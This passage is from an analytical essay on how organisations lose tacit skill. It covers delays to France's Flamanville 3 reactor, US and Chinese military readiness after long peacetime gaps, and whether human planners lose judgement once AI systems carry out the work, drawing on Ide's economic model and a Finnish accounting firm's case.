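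Lost skill explains the bad welds better than it explains the carbon. In *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*, a campaigners' account, Laponche and Labrousse (2026) state that the regulator warned EDF in 2005 about poor quality at Le Creusot, after the forge had lost much of its work. But Areva had also chosen to apply new rules for nuclear pressure equipment several years before it had to, which led to the tests that exposed the carbon. Forgers in the 1980s may have made better steel, or similar steel that nobody examined so closely.

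Most of these faults, unlike the one that ruined the new Fogbank, occurred even though people knew what was required. They knew how to recognise a sound weld and that reinforcement needed its ties. But France had too few people who could do the work reliably and too few inspectors who could spot bad work. Folz found that inspectors were so busy with paperwork that they lost sight of the need to watch the manual work closely.

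### An unfinished design with nobody in charge

EDF had barely begun the detailed engineering when it committed itself to the project. It believed that 40% of this engineering, or 2 million of an expected 5 million hours, would be complete when the first concrete was poured. The total eventually passed 20 million hours, so even if engineers had done those 2 million by then, they had finished only about a tenth of the work. Engineers made some 4,500 design changes during construction, and contractors had to take out and redo equipment they had already installed.

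For years the project had no clearly identified leader. A succession of senior engineers ran it alongside other duties, and EDF appointed a full-time director only in 2015, more than seven years after the first concrete was poured. Too few managers worked at the site, and EDF and its contractors had no shared schedule. According to Folz, the managers were long in denial about the delays and announced the smallest postponement they could each time.

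To make supervision easier, EDF had also cut the number of contracts from more than 500 on the previous series to about 150. This gave a few large companies responsibility for trades they had not always mastered. Many contractors had agreed fixed prices based on the old design. The length of pipe in one contract rose by 140%, and years of argument over such changes damaged relations.

Areva had started building the Finnish reactor more than two years earlier and should have been able to help, but few lessons reached Flamanville. Areva moved many of its engineers to Finland, and it was competing with EDF for export orders while supplying EDF's reactor. Competition gave the laser builders Collins studied a similar reason to withhold what they knew.

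Some of this mismanagement was itself a loss of skill. Folz says EDF had lost some of its ability to direct a large project, and that its design offices had lost touch with industry and sometimes issued specifications nobody could meet. Like the British defence ministry with its submarines, EDF had become worse at judging what it could ask for. Other failings need a different explanation. EDF did not use planning methods that were already common in other industries, but it may never have learned them. It also put part-time managers in charge, although no shortage of experienced staff forced it to do so.

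The plan to restore skills also had a weakness that EDF could have foreseen. Some suppliers, with no prospect of further orders, thought the hiring and investment EDF wanted were excessive. Building one reactor could give individual workers practice without giving a company much reason to train a new generation.

### Taishan and Olkiluoto

Two other sites, one in Finland and one at Taishan in China, started building EPRs in the same decade. China had been building reactors steadily for about 20 years and had several other projects under way while contractors built the two EPRs at Taishan. In Europe, nobody had begun a reactor for more than a decade before the Finnish order.

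| Reactor | First concrete | Planned months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | October 2005 | 48 | About 210 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | 54 | About 220 |
| Taishan 1, China | October 2009 | 52 | 110 |
| Taishan 2, China | April 2010 | 52 | 113 |

The actual times run to the start of normal commercial service, or for Flamanville 3 to the end of its start-up tests in April 2026. They fit the lost-skill explanation well, since builders with recent practice took about half as long as those without it. The two Chinese reactors together cost about €12.4 billion in 2019, almost the same as EDF's estimate at the time for Flamanville 3 alone.

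Taishan had other advantages. It started last, after engineers in Europe had worked out more of the design and made some of the early mistakes. Its managers stayed at the site from the beginning until the reactors were running, alongside many engineers. The site had plenty of room, whereas Flamanville 3 stood on a narrow strip between a cliff and two working reactors. Folz considers the team's presence even more important than the late start, the second reactor or the space. He also stresses China's growing supply of welders. The figures cannot show how many months each advantage saved.

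Even with these advantages, Taishan 1 finished 58 months late. Flamanville 3 was about 166 months late, so an experienced workforce building the same reactor still had roughly a third of that delay. The remaining two-thirds can't all be attributed to lost skill, because the sites also differed in other ways.

Olkiluoto 3 in Finland had a different owner, regulator and form of contract, and Areva ran it instead of EDF, yet it took almost as long as Flamanville. EDF's lack of a project leader is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Flamanville's delay. Both projects began with an immature design and depended on the same supplier and a workforce that was out of practice. These problems probably made one another worse, because experienced builders can often work around incomplete drawings, and complete drawings make the work easier for novices.

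The Chinese do not seem to have built faster by working carelessly. In 2021 operators found damage to about five of the more than 60,000 fuel rods in Taishan 1. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* describes a disturbance at the bottom of the reactor vessel that could make fuel rods leak, and reports that EDF planned stronger fuel for Flamanville as a precaution, which suggests a weakness in the design the two plants share.

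### Whether second reactors go faster

If builders had lost skill, they should recover some of it on the first reactor and build the next one faster. In France's last series before the gap, the time to fuel loading fell from 142 months at Chooz B1 to 98 at Civaux 2, the final reactor of the four. But Taishan 2 took three months longer than Taishan 1. It had started only six months later, so its builders did most of the work before they could learn much from the finished Taishan 1. They also took parts from Taishan 2 whenever Taishan 1 needed a replacement, and made up the lost time later.

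The American experience at Vogtle in Georgia was similar. Vogtle 3 and 4 were the first reactors that American builders had started from scratch and completed in more than three decades. They used a different design, the Westinghouse AP1000, and Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction. Workers poured first concrete for unit 3 in March 2013 and for unit 4 that November. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, so each took a little over ten years. But the main tests before fuel loading, in which operators heat the whole plant to working temperature, took about three months at unit 3 and six weeks at unit 4. The crews had learned, but unit 4 still took as long overall because managers gave priority to unit 3, leaving unit 4 to wait for people and parts.

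EDF is building two EPRs at Hinkley Point C in England, a year apart. It has said that work on the second is going 20% to 30% faster than the same work on the first, about what an ordinary learning curve would predict. EDF has an interest in saying so, because the claim supports the case for building more. The comparison also mostly covers concrete and steelwork. The first reactor is now due in 2030 instead of 2025, and Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike* attributes the latest year of delay to installing mechanical and electrical equipment. The builders have not yet shown how much faster they can do this installation work on the second reactor. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the estimated cost has risen from £18 billion to £35 billion, though the two figures use slightly different price years.

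Repetition has helped less at Saint-Marcel, the factory that makes the reactor vessels. *More issues reported during manufacture of Sizewell C's reactor vessels* (Pashby, 2026) describes an April 2026 inspection of its work for Sizewell C, the English station that will copy Hinkley's design. British inspectors found that the factory was reporting more departures from specification than it had for Hinkley. A higher count can mean that staff are reporting faults more honestly, but it is still disappointing at a plant whose skills Folz had urged the industry to rebuild. Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts is also wary of relying on a copied design. It noted in *Sizewell C* (2026) that no comparable nuclear station anywhere had been finished on time and on budget.

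Second reactors seem to bring real savings in labour, but building two almost at once does little to shorten the time each takes. A company that wants the full benefit needs to let the same people finish one stage and then repeat it, which requires a steady series of orders.

### The next six reactors

When Folz's findings came out in October 2019, Le Maire gave EDF a month to produce a plan to address the skills shortage and the other problems. EDF responded that December with the Excell programme, which covered welding, the quality of suppliers' work and project management. EDF and other industrial companies later opened a welding school near Cherbourg, not far from Flamanville. A school can teach people to weld, but they take longer to become experienced, and in 2022 the Financial Times' *EDF's problems pile up as full nationalisation looms* still listed a lack of experienced welders among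 EDF's problems.

Progress since then has been uneven. In its review of 2025, ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, judged that the supply chain "still has weaknesses" and that EDF had to keep supporting it. The regulator is trying to examine designs and manufacturing earlier, to find faults before parts are installed. It has already reviewed the main components of the next reactors, which allowed manufacturers to start work on those components.

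Those reactors are six EPR2s, in pairs at three existing sites. The EPR2 is a revised EPR that is supposed to be easier to build. Folz had recommended improvements of this kind, but warned that too many changes would make France lose the experience it had gained at great expense and bring back the problems of building the first reactor of a design. Lockheed had trouble carrying its experience over to a modified TriStar, which supports his warning.

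EDF has also turned to China, where French engineers helped build and run the first large commercial reactors, at Daya Bay, in the 1980s and 1990s. EDF now sends teams to spend a month with Chinese builders, according to European Business Magazine, whose account is enthusiastic and thinly sourced. A month is long enough to see how a site is organised, though Collins's sapphire study suggests that visitors may need the experts to come back with them and help. The magazine says Chinese builders start making parts while engineers are still refining the design, which is close to what went wrong at Flamanville. This may work for Chinese companies because they have practice in tracking changes and have built similar reactors before, so a visitor who copied only this method could do harm.

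*EDF Aiming For 70-Month Construction Target For New EPR2 Nuclear Plants* (Davies, 2026) reports that EDF wants to build an EPR2 in 70 months, which would be faster than Taishan and all three of the older French reactors Folz used for comparison. That pace might be possible late in a long series, but it would be a poor basis for promising the first reactor. The official schedule is more cautious, with construction starting in 2027 and the first reactor due in 2038 at the earliest, according to World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026). The same article reports that the Court of Auditors now puts the cost of all six reactors at €84 billion in 2025 prices. EDF's estimate was €72.8 billion in 2020 prices, and inflation probably accounts for most of the difference.

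EDF has prepared more carefully this time. It delayed its final investment decision while engineers advanced the design, and in July 2026 it brought in the engineering company Technip Energies to help manage construction (World Nuclear News, *EDF teams up with Technip Energies for EPR2 delivery*, 2026). Hervé Guillou, a former head of the shipbuilder Naval Group, reviewed the programme's readiness and was broadly positive. EDF was due to make the investment decision by the end of 2026 (Deye, *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*, 2026).

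An order for six reactors would give suppliers a reason to hire and train people, which an order for one did not. But the European Commission has been investigating the planned French subsidies since April, and suppliers that wait for its decision may lose people who have only recently finished Flamanville 3. In November, anonymous sources told the press that EDF was already recruiting and placing orders before the Commission's approval, according to nuclear-news' *European Commission Investigates State Aid for EDF's EPR2 Reactors* (2026). If that is true, EDF is taking a financial risk to keep the workforce together. Flamanville 3 has been out of service since late September for its first full inspection, which EDF (2026) expected to last about 350 days. Workers will replace the lid of the reactor vessel during the inspection.

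## Armed forces without recent war experience

EDF learned what French industry had forgotten by trying to build a reactor, but armed forces can't reasonably start a war to find out what they have forgotten. They often go a generation without the kind of war they prepare for, while their commanders still choose aims, draw up plans and advise governments on what is feasible. Armed forces are therefore the closest historical test of whether strategic competence can survive when nobody carries out the plans.

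The gaps in the four cases below range from about a decade to nearly half a century:

| Force and task | Last experience | Next test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, fighting insurgents | Vietnam, until 1973 | Iraq, 2003 | 30 years |
| US Air Force, nuclear operations | No nuclear attack since 1945; last full exercise in 1995 | Handling errors, 2006–2007 | 11 years since the exercise |
| US Navy, battles between fleets | War with Spain, 1898 | War with Japan, 1941 | 43 years |
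| China, any major war | Vietnam, 1979 | None yet | 47 years so far |

### What the Army put aside after Vietnam

When an insurgency began in Iraq in the late summer of 2003, the US Army was better than any other at defeating conventional armies, but it had no current doctrine for fighting guerrillas. Doctrine is an army's official account of how it fights, and it guides training and equipment purchases. The Army had not published a field manual on counterinsurgency for more than 20 years, according to *The Evolution and Importance of Army/Marine Corps Field Manual 3-24, Counterinsurgency* by Nagl, who served in Iraq and helped write the next manual. He says the Army also lacked some of the equipment it needed against roadside bombs and had not taught its soldiers that success depends on protecting the population.

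Commanders also misjudged what kind of war they were fighting. RealClearWorld's *Birth of Modern Counterinsurgency* (2009) quotes an early study by the chief war planner of the 101st Airborne Division, who found the Army unable to recognise "a war of rebellion, a people's war" even while fighting one. Troops who shoot and manoeuvre well can still fail if their commanders make this mistake.

Retirement explains little of this. General Jack Keane, once the Army's second most senior officer, told an interviewer that after Vietnam "we purged ourselves" of everything to do with insurgency, because it reminded them of how the country had lost. Keane had served for 37 years, so he must have joined during the Vietnam War. Some of the Army's leaders in 2003 were therefore old enough to have first-hand experience of an insurgency, but the Army had stopped teaching the subject long before.

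Crane (2002) described this process in *Avoiding Vietnam*, six months before the invasion of Iraq. He argued that American officers had tried to forget counterinsurgency by concentrating on conventional war, and rejected the common belief that losing a war makes an army learn. The officers also disagreed about the lessons of Vietnam. Simmons (2010), in *U.S. Counterinsurgency Doctrine (1980-2003)*, describes the influence of Colonel Harry Summers, whose book *On Strategy* argued that the Army had paid too much attention to the insurgents and too little to the conventional threat. An officer who accepted this could drop counterinsurgency and think he was applying the lesson of Vietnam.

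The Army had good reasons to change its focus. It faced a large Soviet army in Europe, and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War had just shown how destructive modern conventional battles could be. Crane accepts that the change eventually produced the force that won the Gulf War in 1991. No army can train equally well for every kind of war. But keeping a small school and an up-to-date manual on counterinsurgency would have cost little, as would keeping better records of Fogbank.

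Rebuilding the doctrine took more than three years, and most of that time passed before the Army decided to start serious work. It issued an interim manual in October 2004, which an Army history describes as very tactical. Work on a full replacement sped up a year later, when General David Petraeus took charge of doctrine after two tours in Iraq. He chose Crane to lead the writing team, which produced a draft in two months. Journalists, academics and human rights advocates then criticised the draft at a conference, and the Army and Marine Corps published the final version in December 2006.

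The writers worked quickly because much of the knowledge had survived outside the Army. One of their main sources for general principles was a book by David Galula, a French officer who had fought in Algeria. They could also ask veterans who had just returned from Iraq and Afghanistan which of those principles still applied.

A good manual is weak evidence that an army has recovered its judgement. Readers downloaded this one more than 1.5 million times in its first month, which shows interest but not results. Nagl was praising his own team's work. The manual was nearly 15 years old when the United States left Afghanistan in 2021 and the Taliban took over. The Army's commanders may never have fully regained the skill, or political leaders may have set an aim that skill could not achieve.

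### The decline of the nuclear mission

In late 2006, the US Air Force twice shipped parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan, which had ordered helicopter batteries. It did not properly recover the parts until March 2008. In August 2007, airmen moved nuclear weapons from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without authorisation. Defense Secretary Gates appointed a panel under James Schlesinger, who had held the same office in the 1970s, to find out what had gone wrong.

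In *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management traced the decline to the end of the Cold War. Strategic Air Command, which had run the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, closed in 1992, and the Air Force divided its work among organisations with other priorities. In 1992, 10 of each bomber crew's 12 training missions were nuclear. By 2006, new crews commonly arrived certified only for conventional combat. The Air Force had held no large exercise of the whole nuclear mission since 1995. Most of the changes seemed unremarkable at the time, and few senior officials noticed their combined effect until the incidents.

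Inspections should have given an earlier warning, but inspectors' average nuclear experience fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 in 2007, and units got 72 hours' notice of even a "no-notice" inspection. Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour's notice. According to the task force, units passed only five of ten nuclear safety inspections in fiscal 2003, but all 18 in fiscal 2006 and 2007. The Taiwan shipments and the Minot flight both took place in fiscal 2007. The organisation was losing experienced people, so real improvement on that scale is unlikely, and the perfect record probably reflects easier inspections or better preparation for them.

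The panel's second report, *Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission* (2008), covered more than the Air Force and is more relevant to strategic judgement. The panel found that many senior military and civilian leaders "lack the foundation of experience" needed to understand nuclear deterrence. The Joint Staff, which supports the president's chief military adviser, no longer did its own analysis of nuclear operations, and the regional commands had lost much or all of their ability to plan for them.

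There is much less evidence of a decline in leaders' judgement than of a decline in weapons handling. The lost parts and misplaced weapons were plain errors, but no nuclear crisis had tested whether leaders would make worse decisions than their predecessors. The panel relied heavily on interviews and its members' own knowledge, and several members had spent much of their careers on nuclear policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argued that the panel had moved from fixing a problem to promoting nuclear weapons, partly because Gates had also asked it to strengthen confidence in the deterrent. The objection is fair for some of the panel's broader claims, but it doesn't affect the training and inspection figures.

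The Navy did better over the same period. Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reports Schlesinger's view that the Navy's commitment to the nuclear mission had held relatively steady because it kept that mission within one organisation. Its missile submarines also kept patrolling, so their crews practised nearly everything except firing in war. The comparison suggests that a force can keep its skills through a long peace if some of its people continuously do work close to what they would do in war. The panel still expected knowledge of nuclear policy to decline among admirals who had never served in submarines, so a service can keep skilled crews while its senior officers lose the background needed to direct them.

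### War games before the Pacific war

When Japan attacked the US Navy in 1941, the Navy had not fought a battle between fleets since 1898. The even-age calculation given earlier implies that nobody still serving had first-hand experience of one. Yet the Navy won the largest naval war in history, and many of its leaders partly credited the war games they had played at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island.

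The college taught mainly through war games between the world wars, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", which usually simulated all or part of a war against Japan. Officers who had specialised in one kind of ship learned how a whole fleet fought together. Both sides had large numbers of aircraft, and many students considered for the first time how aeroplanes or submarines would change naval warfare.

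The games also had close links with real operations. College staff served as umpires in the Fleet Problems, the Navy's large exercises at sea, and did tours on the war planning staff in Washington. An instructor who had watched a fleet refuel or lose its way in bad weather could use that knowledge in the games. Students returned to the college for later postings and stayed in touch with their teachers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic* notes that future wartime leaders such as Chester Nimitz and Ernest King already held senior positions by 1941.

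Nimitz later claimed that "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics" had surprised him and his colleagues in the Pacific. Sea History (2020) notes that he said this in a speech at the college and was playing to his audience. He can't have meant it literally, since the war began with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor that sank or damaged much of the American battle fleet.

The Navy's officers also misjudged torpedoes. They greatly underestimated the range of Japan's best torpedo, and for well over a year their own submarines fired torpedoes that often ran too deep or failed to explode. Players in Newport could not have discovered either problem, because umpires had to rely on what they believed each torpedo could do. Enough live firings before the war would have exposed the faults in the American torpedoes.

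It is hard to tell how much the games contributed to victory. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) describes their role in American doctrine and planning as "foundational", but the United States also built far more ships and aircraft than Japan could. Japan's navy also had a strong gaming tradition and still lost. Map distances were among the few things in the games that were certain to be right, so the games most plausibly helped officers understand the size of the problem, such as how far the fleet would have to travel and how many bases it would need on the way.

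### What players cannot learn from a game

A war game can reveal that two parts of a plan conflict or that a commander has forgotten about fuel. Unlike reading a plan, it also gives players an opponent who is trying to beat them. But players learn about the world only as the designers have described it, and if a rule is wrong, more practice makes the error harder to see.

Suppose a wargame's rules give each missile a 70% chance of hitting, and a captain fires ten missiles at a ship that takes four hits to sink. If each shot is independent, the plan works in about 99% of games. If the real chance of a hit is 20%, the plan works only 12% of the time. A thousand games would give the captain a precise estimate of how often the plan works under the rules, and good reason to feel confident within the game, but they wouldn't reveal that the assumed hit rate was wrong. Warhead designers who certify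 by simulation face the same danger.

Designers find it especially hard to represent people. They can look up the range of a missile, but they have to guess whether a tired officer will disobey a bad order, or whether an enemy will surrender after losing a city. These guesses matter most for strategy, because strategic plans usually depend on how opponents and allies react.

How leaders use the results of war games also matters. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* says that Japanese officers between the wars came to treat the insights from their games as evidence. They had credited earlier games with helping them defeat Russia in 1904–05, and that success may have made later results seem more reliable than they were. The Schlesinger panel found that some Air Force games served to win "buy-in" for priorities that leaders had already chosen. It then recommended smaller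 games to shape attitudes within the service towards nuclear weapons. Such games may persuade officers that deterrence matters, but they aren't meant to test whether current ideas about deterrence are mistaken.

Exercises with real troops are better at exposing broken radios and missing spare parts. But peacetime commanders usually know roughly what will happen and when, and a bad exercise could hurt their careers. Heath (2025) points out in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that Russia regularly held large exercises before performing poorly in Ukraine in 2022. He sees only a weak correlation between how armed forces train in peacetime and how they fight.

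Training can still be useful despite that finding. Almost every army trains, so the amount of training can't explain much of the difference between good and bad armies, but how honest the training is might. An exercise is more informative if the opposing side is free to win, the timing is a surprise and commanders can report failure without ruining their careers. The Air Force's 72-hour warnings show how easily an organisation can lose these conditions while still holding the exercises.

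### China's untested forces

China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and the two countries continued to clash during the 1980s. Since then, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have fought no major war. China now has more warships than the United States, and it has thousands of missiles that could threaten American ships and aircraft near Taiwan. Heath, a researcher at RAND, notes that since 1979 outsiders have had no first-hand evidence of how the PLA fights. They have to judge it from its writings, exercises, and missions such as anti-piracy patrols.

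Even the veterans of China's 1979 war with Vietnam know little about the war China is now preparing for. The 1979 war was fought mostly on land, whereas a war over Taiwan would mainly involve aircraft, ships and missiles. RAND's *Vietnam Is the Chinese Military's Preferred Warm-Up Fight* (2019) therefore concludes that the experience offers "virtually zero" lessons. However, the PLA suffered heavy losses in Vietnam, and Heath says the shock helped to start its modernisation, so the war was useful mainly because it revealed the army's poor condition.

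China's leaders have removed two of the few senior officers who had been in combat. In January 2026 they announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who had both fought against Vietnam, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*. China's legislature formally dismissed them from their state military posts in August, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026). By then the purges had reduced the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, from seven members to two, Xi Jinping and the official in charge of disciplinary investigations.

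Losing their tactical knowledge probably matters little, since both men must have been fairly junior when they fought on land decades ago. But they may have been better placed than most colleagues to warn Xi that a plan would fail in combat. Their dismissal may also discourage the remaining generals from giving unwelcome advice. Before the Pacific war, the US Navy also had no recent experience of fleet battles, but its future leaders had spent years in senior posts and knew one another well.

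Analysts disagree about what the purges mean. Wuthnow, in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, uses officers' biographies to argue that most of the removals aimed to clean up corrupt parts of the PLA, in support of Xi's goal of making it ready for combat by 2027. He thinks the scale of the purges has probably set that goal back. Heath doubts that combat readiness has been the PLA's main purpose.

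In *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars* (2026), Heath argues that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. Political officers share authority with commanders, party committees must approve major decisions, and soldiers spend up to 40% of their training time on political study. These arrangements make a coup less likely but also slow decisions and reward loyalty over skill. In his view, American war games about Taiwan show more about modern missiles than about the PLA, because any country with the same missiles in the same place would pose much the same threat.

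If Heath is right, the long peace is only part of the PLA's problem, and a war would not necessarily fix it. The Soviet Union fought better after 1942, when Stalin reduced the power of political officers, but it had already lost enormous numbers of men. Heath may underestimate how capable a force a government can build while keeping political control, since he acknowledges that the Soviet, German and Japanese armies combined ideology with military skill in the Second World War. His description of American forces as the world's leading "warfighting" military also depends heavily on victories over weaker opponents such as Iraq.

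Heath's RAND colleagues Cozad, Gierlack and others (2023) gave a more mixed assessment in *Preparing for Great Power Conflict*. They found that the PLA had spent three decades studying how the United States fights and applying the lessons in its concepts, experiments and training. Because the PLA concentrates on one opponent in one region, it might be able to inflict extremely heavy losses on American forces that intervened. The researchers judged, however, that American forces were better trained and better at adapting. A long peace might therefore matter less in the first days of a war over Taiwan, when China could follow a rehearsed plan, and much more in the following months. Heath himself accepts that China might win an opening clash near the island.

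Chinese officers at least know that they are untested. They were already debating the problem in 2015, and Chinese military media still harshly criticise the force's readiness. Knowing what they lack may protect them from some mistakes, as with the younger warhead designers whom Sims studied. But it could also tempt leaders to start a fight to gain experience. The 2019 RAND commentary suggests that the PLA would prefer Vietnam as a warm-up opponent, and Heath lists a small clash with a neighbour among the signs that would show China had become serious about fighting the United States.

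### Experience of the wrong war

Recent experience does not guarantee success either. Iraq's army had fought Iran for eight years before an American-led coalition routed it in 1991. The United States had fought no major war since Vietnam, and most of its soldiers had never been in one. Better technology explains much of the result, and Heath also blames Saddam Hussein's measures to prevent a coup. Iraq's long war evidently did little to prepare its commanders for a faster and better-equipped enemy.

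Some forces on the winning side had also prepared for the wrong war. The head of Strategic Air Command said afterwards that neither its culture nor its supplies had been ready for a conventional war of that size. The Air Force responded by retraining bomber crews for conventional missions, and as conventional wars continued through the 1990s and 2000s, officers with that experience took over most of the senior posts. Each change made sense after the last war, but together they produced the neglect that the Schlesinger panel found in 2008.

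Experience misleads in this way partly because officers who do well in one war win promotion and trust the methods that worked for them. A force that has never fought may have only theory to rely on, but its officers have fewer personal successes to unlearn. In Vietnam, an American army with recent experience of conventional war overrode new ideas from its own members, according to General Peter Schoomaker, a later head of the Army, quoted by Nagl.

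The same concern now applies to American preparations for a war with China. American forces gained a great deal of combat experience after 2001, but Cozad and colleagues point out that these forces fought much weaker and less well-equipped opponents. American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could usually count on air support, working satellites and safe supply routes from the United States, but they might lose all three in a war with China. Still, they learned to keep units supplied far from home for years and to change plans when the enemy did something unexpected, skills that Chinese officers have had little chance to practise.

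Veterans of a different kind of war are most useful when they can separate what they learned about war in general from what they learned about one enemy. Exercises can help them do this if the opposing side is allowed to cut off their communications or destroy their headquarters. Reading about other countries' wars can also help, as China's People's Liberation Army has assumed for three decades.

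The US Army is giving more attention to major wars, as it did after Vietnam. Army historians wrote in *TRADOC and the Release of FM 3-24, Counterinsurgency* (2023) that the current counterinsurgency manual dated from 2014. An officer who was 25 when the Army published the 2006 version will be 55 in 2036, so most of those who learned counterinsurgency in Iraq will have retired by about then.

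## Human strategy when machines carry out the plans

A military that has not fought for a generation still drills, sails and repairs its equipment, so its commanders keep some contact with the work they direct. If AI systems carried out the plans, people might lose even that contact. They would choose what to build or do, machines would do it, and eventually none of the people choosing would ever have done the work themselves. They might then become bad at choosing. No organisation has worked this way for a generation, so this concern rests mostly on argument, and researchers have measured only parts of it.

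### The argument in five steps

1. Choosing good aims and plans depends on knowing what it is like to carry them out, including what tends to go wrong and how long things take.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and people get it by doing the work or by working beside someone who does.
3. If AI does the work, new people never do it.
4. Once the last experienced people have retired, those who set the aims can no longer tell good ones from bad.
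5. They may not notice, because the work still gets done.

The cases of lapsed production support the second step best. People who built lasers, and later missiles, learned from others who had done the work and seldom from documents alone. But planners also need a lot of knowledge that anyone can look up. EDF's planners could have made a better estimate for Flamanville 3 from the records of earlier French reactors, even without construction experience. A bad plan is therefore weak evidence of lost experience unless the planners also lacked the written facts.

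There is less evidence for the first and fourth steps. Britain's defence ministry struggled to judge its submarine programme soon after giving up design work, which is consistent with both steps, though the ministry had also signed away much of its power to intervene. But American naval officers planned well for a kind of fleet war none of them had fought, helped by war games and long careers at sea.

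The production cases also differ from the AI case because in all of them the work stopped or shrank. With AI the work would continue, tools and suppliers would stay in use, and the machines might keep improving. People who try to reopen a closed factory discover what has been forgotten, but those who direct a busy automated one might never find out. That makes the fifth step more plausible, though it also makes the forgetting less harmful for as long as the machines work. None of the production cases can show what happens to people's judgement when the work goes on well without them.

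The fifth step has some support, because warhead designers came to trust their calculations too much during a three-year pause in testing. But younger designers after 1992 knew quite well what they lacked, so people don't always overlook their own inexperience.

### How much of the work AI already does

The third step is partly a question of fact, and the best figures come from AI companies. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) notes that Anthropic has said AI wrote about 90% of the code of its programming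 tool, Claude Code.

These numbers measure different things. A company can have AI write nearly all of its code while its engineers still divide up the problem, choose the design and step in when the AI fails, which also gives them practice. The figures also come from AI companies, which presumably adopt their own tools sooner than a shipyard would.

*Stack Underflow*, a summer 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, suggests what the change does to individuals. It is a first-hand account by a software engineer with more than ten years' experience who now hands much of the job to an AI agent. The engineer took a coding test, partly for fun, and gave up almost at once. The problem was simple, and the engineer could have taught someone else the solution but could no longer write it. This is one person's story, but that person works with code every day.

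### Ide's model of junior work

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide (2026) models how automating junior work could slow the passing on of tacit knowledge even if no junior loses a job. In the model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts differ in skill, and each needs several novices for routine tasks. A novice who has worked for an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

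Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they start with no money. They cannot borrow against their future earnings, because a lender can neither verify nor repossess tacit knowledge. Instead, they accept low wages. Since wages cannot fall below zero, the best experts have more applicants than places. The least skilled experts cannot afford to hire anyone, so their methods are lost, while the best experts pass theirs on to several novices at a time.

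If each working expert trains *n* novices, output eventually grows each period by a factor of

n^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptional skill is less rare. Ide then lets machines take over some of the novices' tasks. Output rises at once, because the machines do those tasks better and because the novices they displace go to less skilled experts, who can now afford to produce. But the displaced novices also learn from worse teachers and later become worse teachers themselves.

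In Ide's illustration θ is 0.5, machines are twice as productive as novices, and automation cuts the novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth per period then falls from about 30% (1.7^0.5 ≈ 1.30) to about 10% (1.2^0.5 ≈ 1.10). His formulas give the following path, with output at the start set to 100 for the economy that does not automate:

| Periods after adoption | Output without the new automation | Output with it |
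|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 |

Ide's discount rate suggests periods of ten years, so the automated economy would be ahead for almost 30 years and behind from then on. He chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. Even so, managers who judged the change by its first two decades would think it a clear success.

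Automation can even leave people worse off in total, if they give enough weight to the future. A leading expert who replaces a novice with a machine gains the extra output now. The novice loses training that would have raised their earnings for decades and that they would have passed on to others, but they cannot pay the expert to keep the position open.

The opposite can also happen. If machines save experts enough supervision time, the best experts can take on more projects and train more novices in total. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also speeds up learning, and automating chores that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than these cases, but says the overall effect could go either way.

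The model assumes the second step of the argument and does not test it. In the model, novices can absorb an expert's judgement only by doing routine work nearby. Ide cites some evidence that people do learn by working near experts. Emanuel and colleagues studied a large company whose offices closed and then reopened, and found that younger engineers got more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues and later wrote better code.

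Ide's main result is also milder than the fourth step. In his model, expertise grows more slowly but does not disappear, because the best experts always train somebody. Growth stops only if automation leaves each expert with work for at most one novice, and with less work than that, some novices get no training. The argument about strategy depends on the extreme case, in which machines do all the work and nobody learns it.

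### An accounting firm switches off its software

Ide's model barely addresses whether people would notice the loss. Some evidence comes from a Finnish company that relied on a machine for years and then switched it off. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, call the company AccComp. It has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps accounts for other businesses. Part of that work is spreading the cost of buildings and machinery over the years they are used. The accounting rules and the tax rules can give different amounts, and an accountant who fails to track the difference may face a large mismatch years later.

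AccComp bought a specialised program for this in 2008. It was conventional software, not AI, and it worked extremely well. It calculated the amounts, filled in the tax forms and drafted answers to the questions the tax office was likely to ask. The accountants gradually stopped checking its results. Some stopped paying attention in training sessions about changes in the law because they expected the program to handle them. The program could show how it had calculated each amount, but the staff rarely looked at this. AccComp had foreseen some of this danger and made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but it never tested what the staff still knew.

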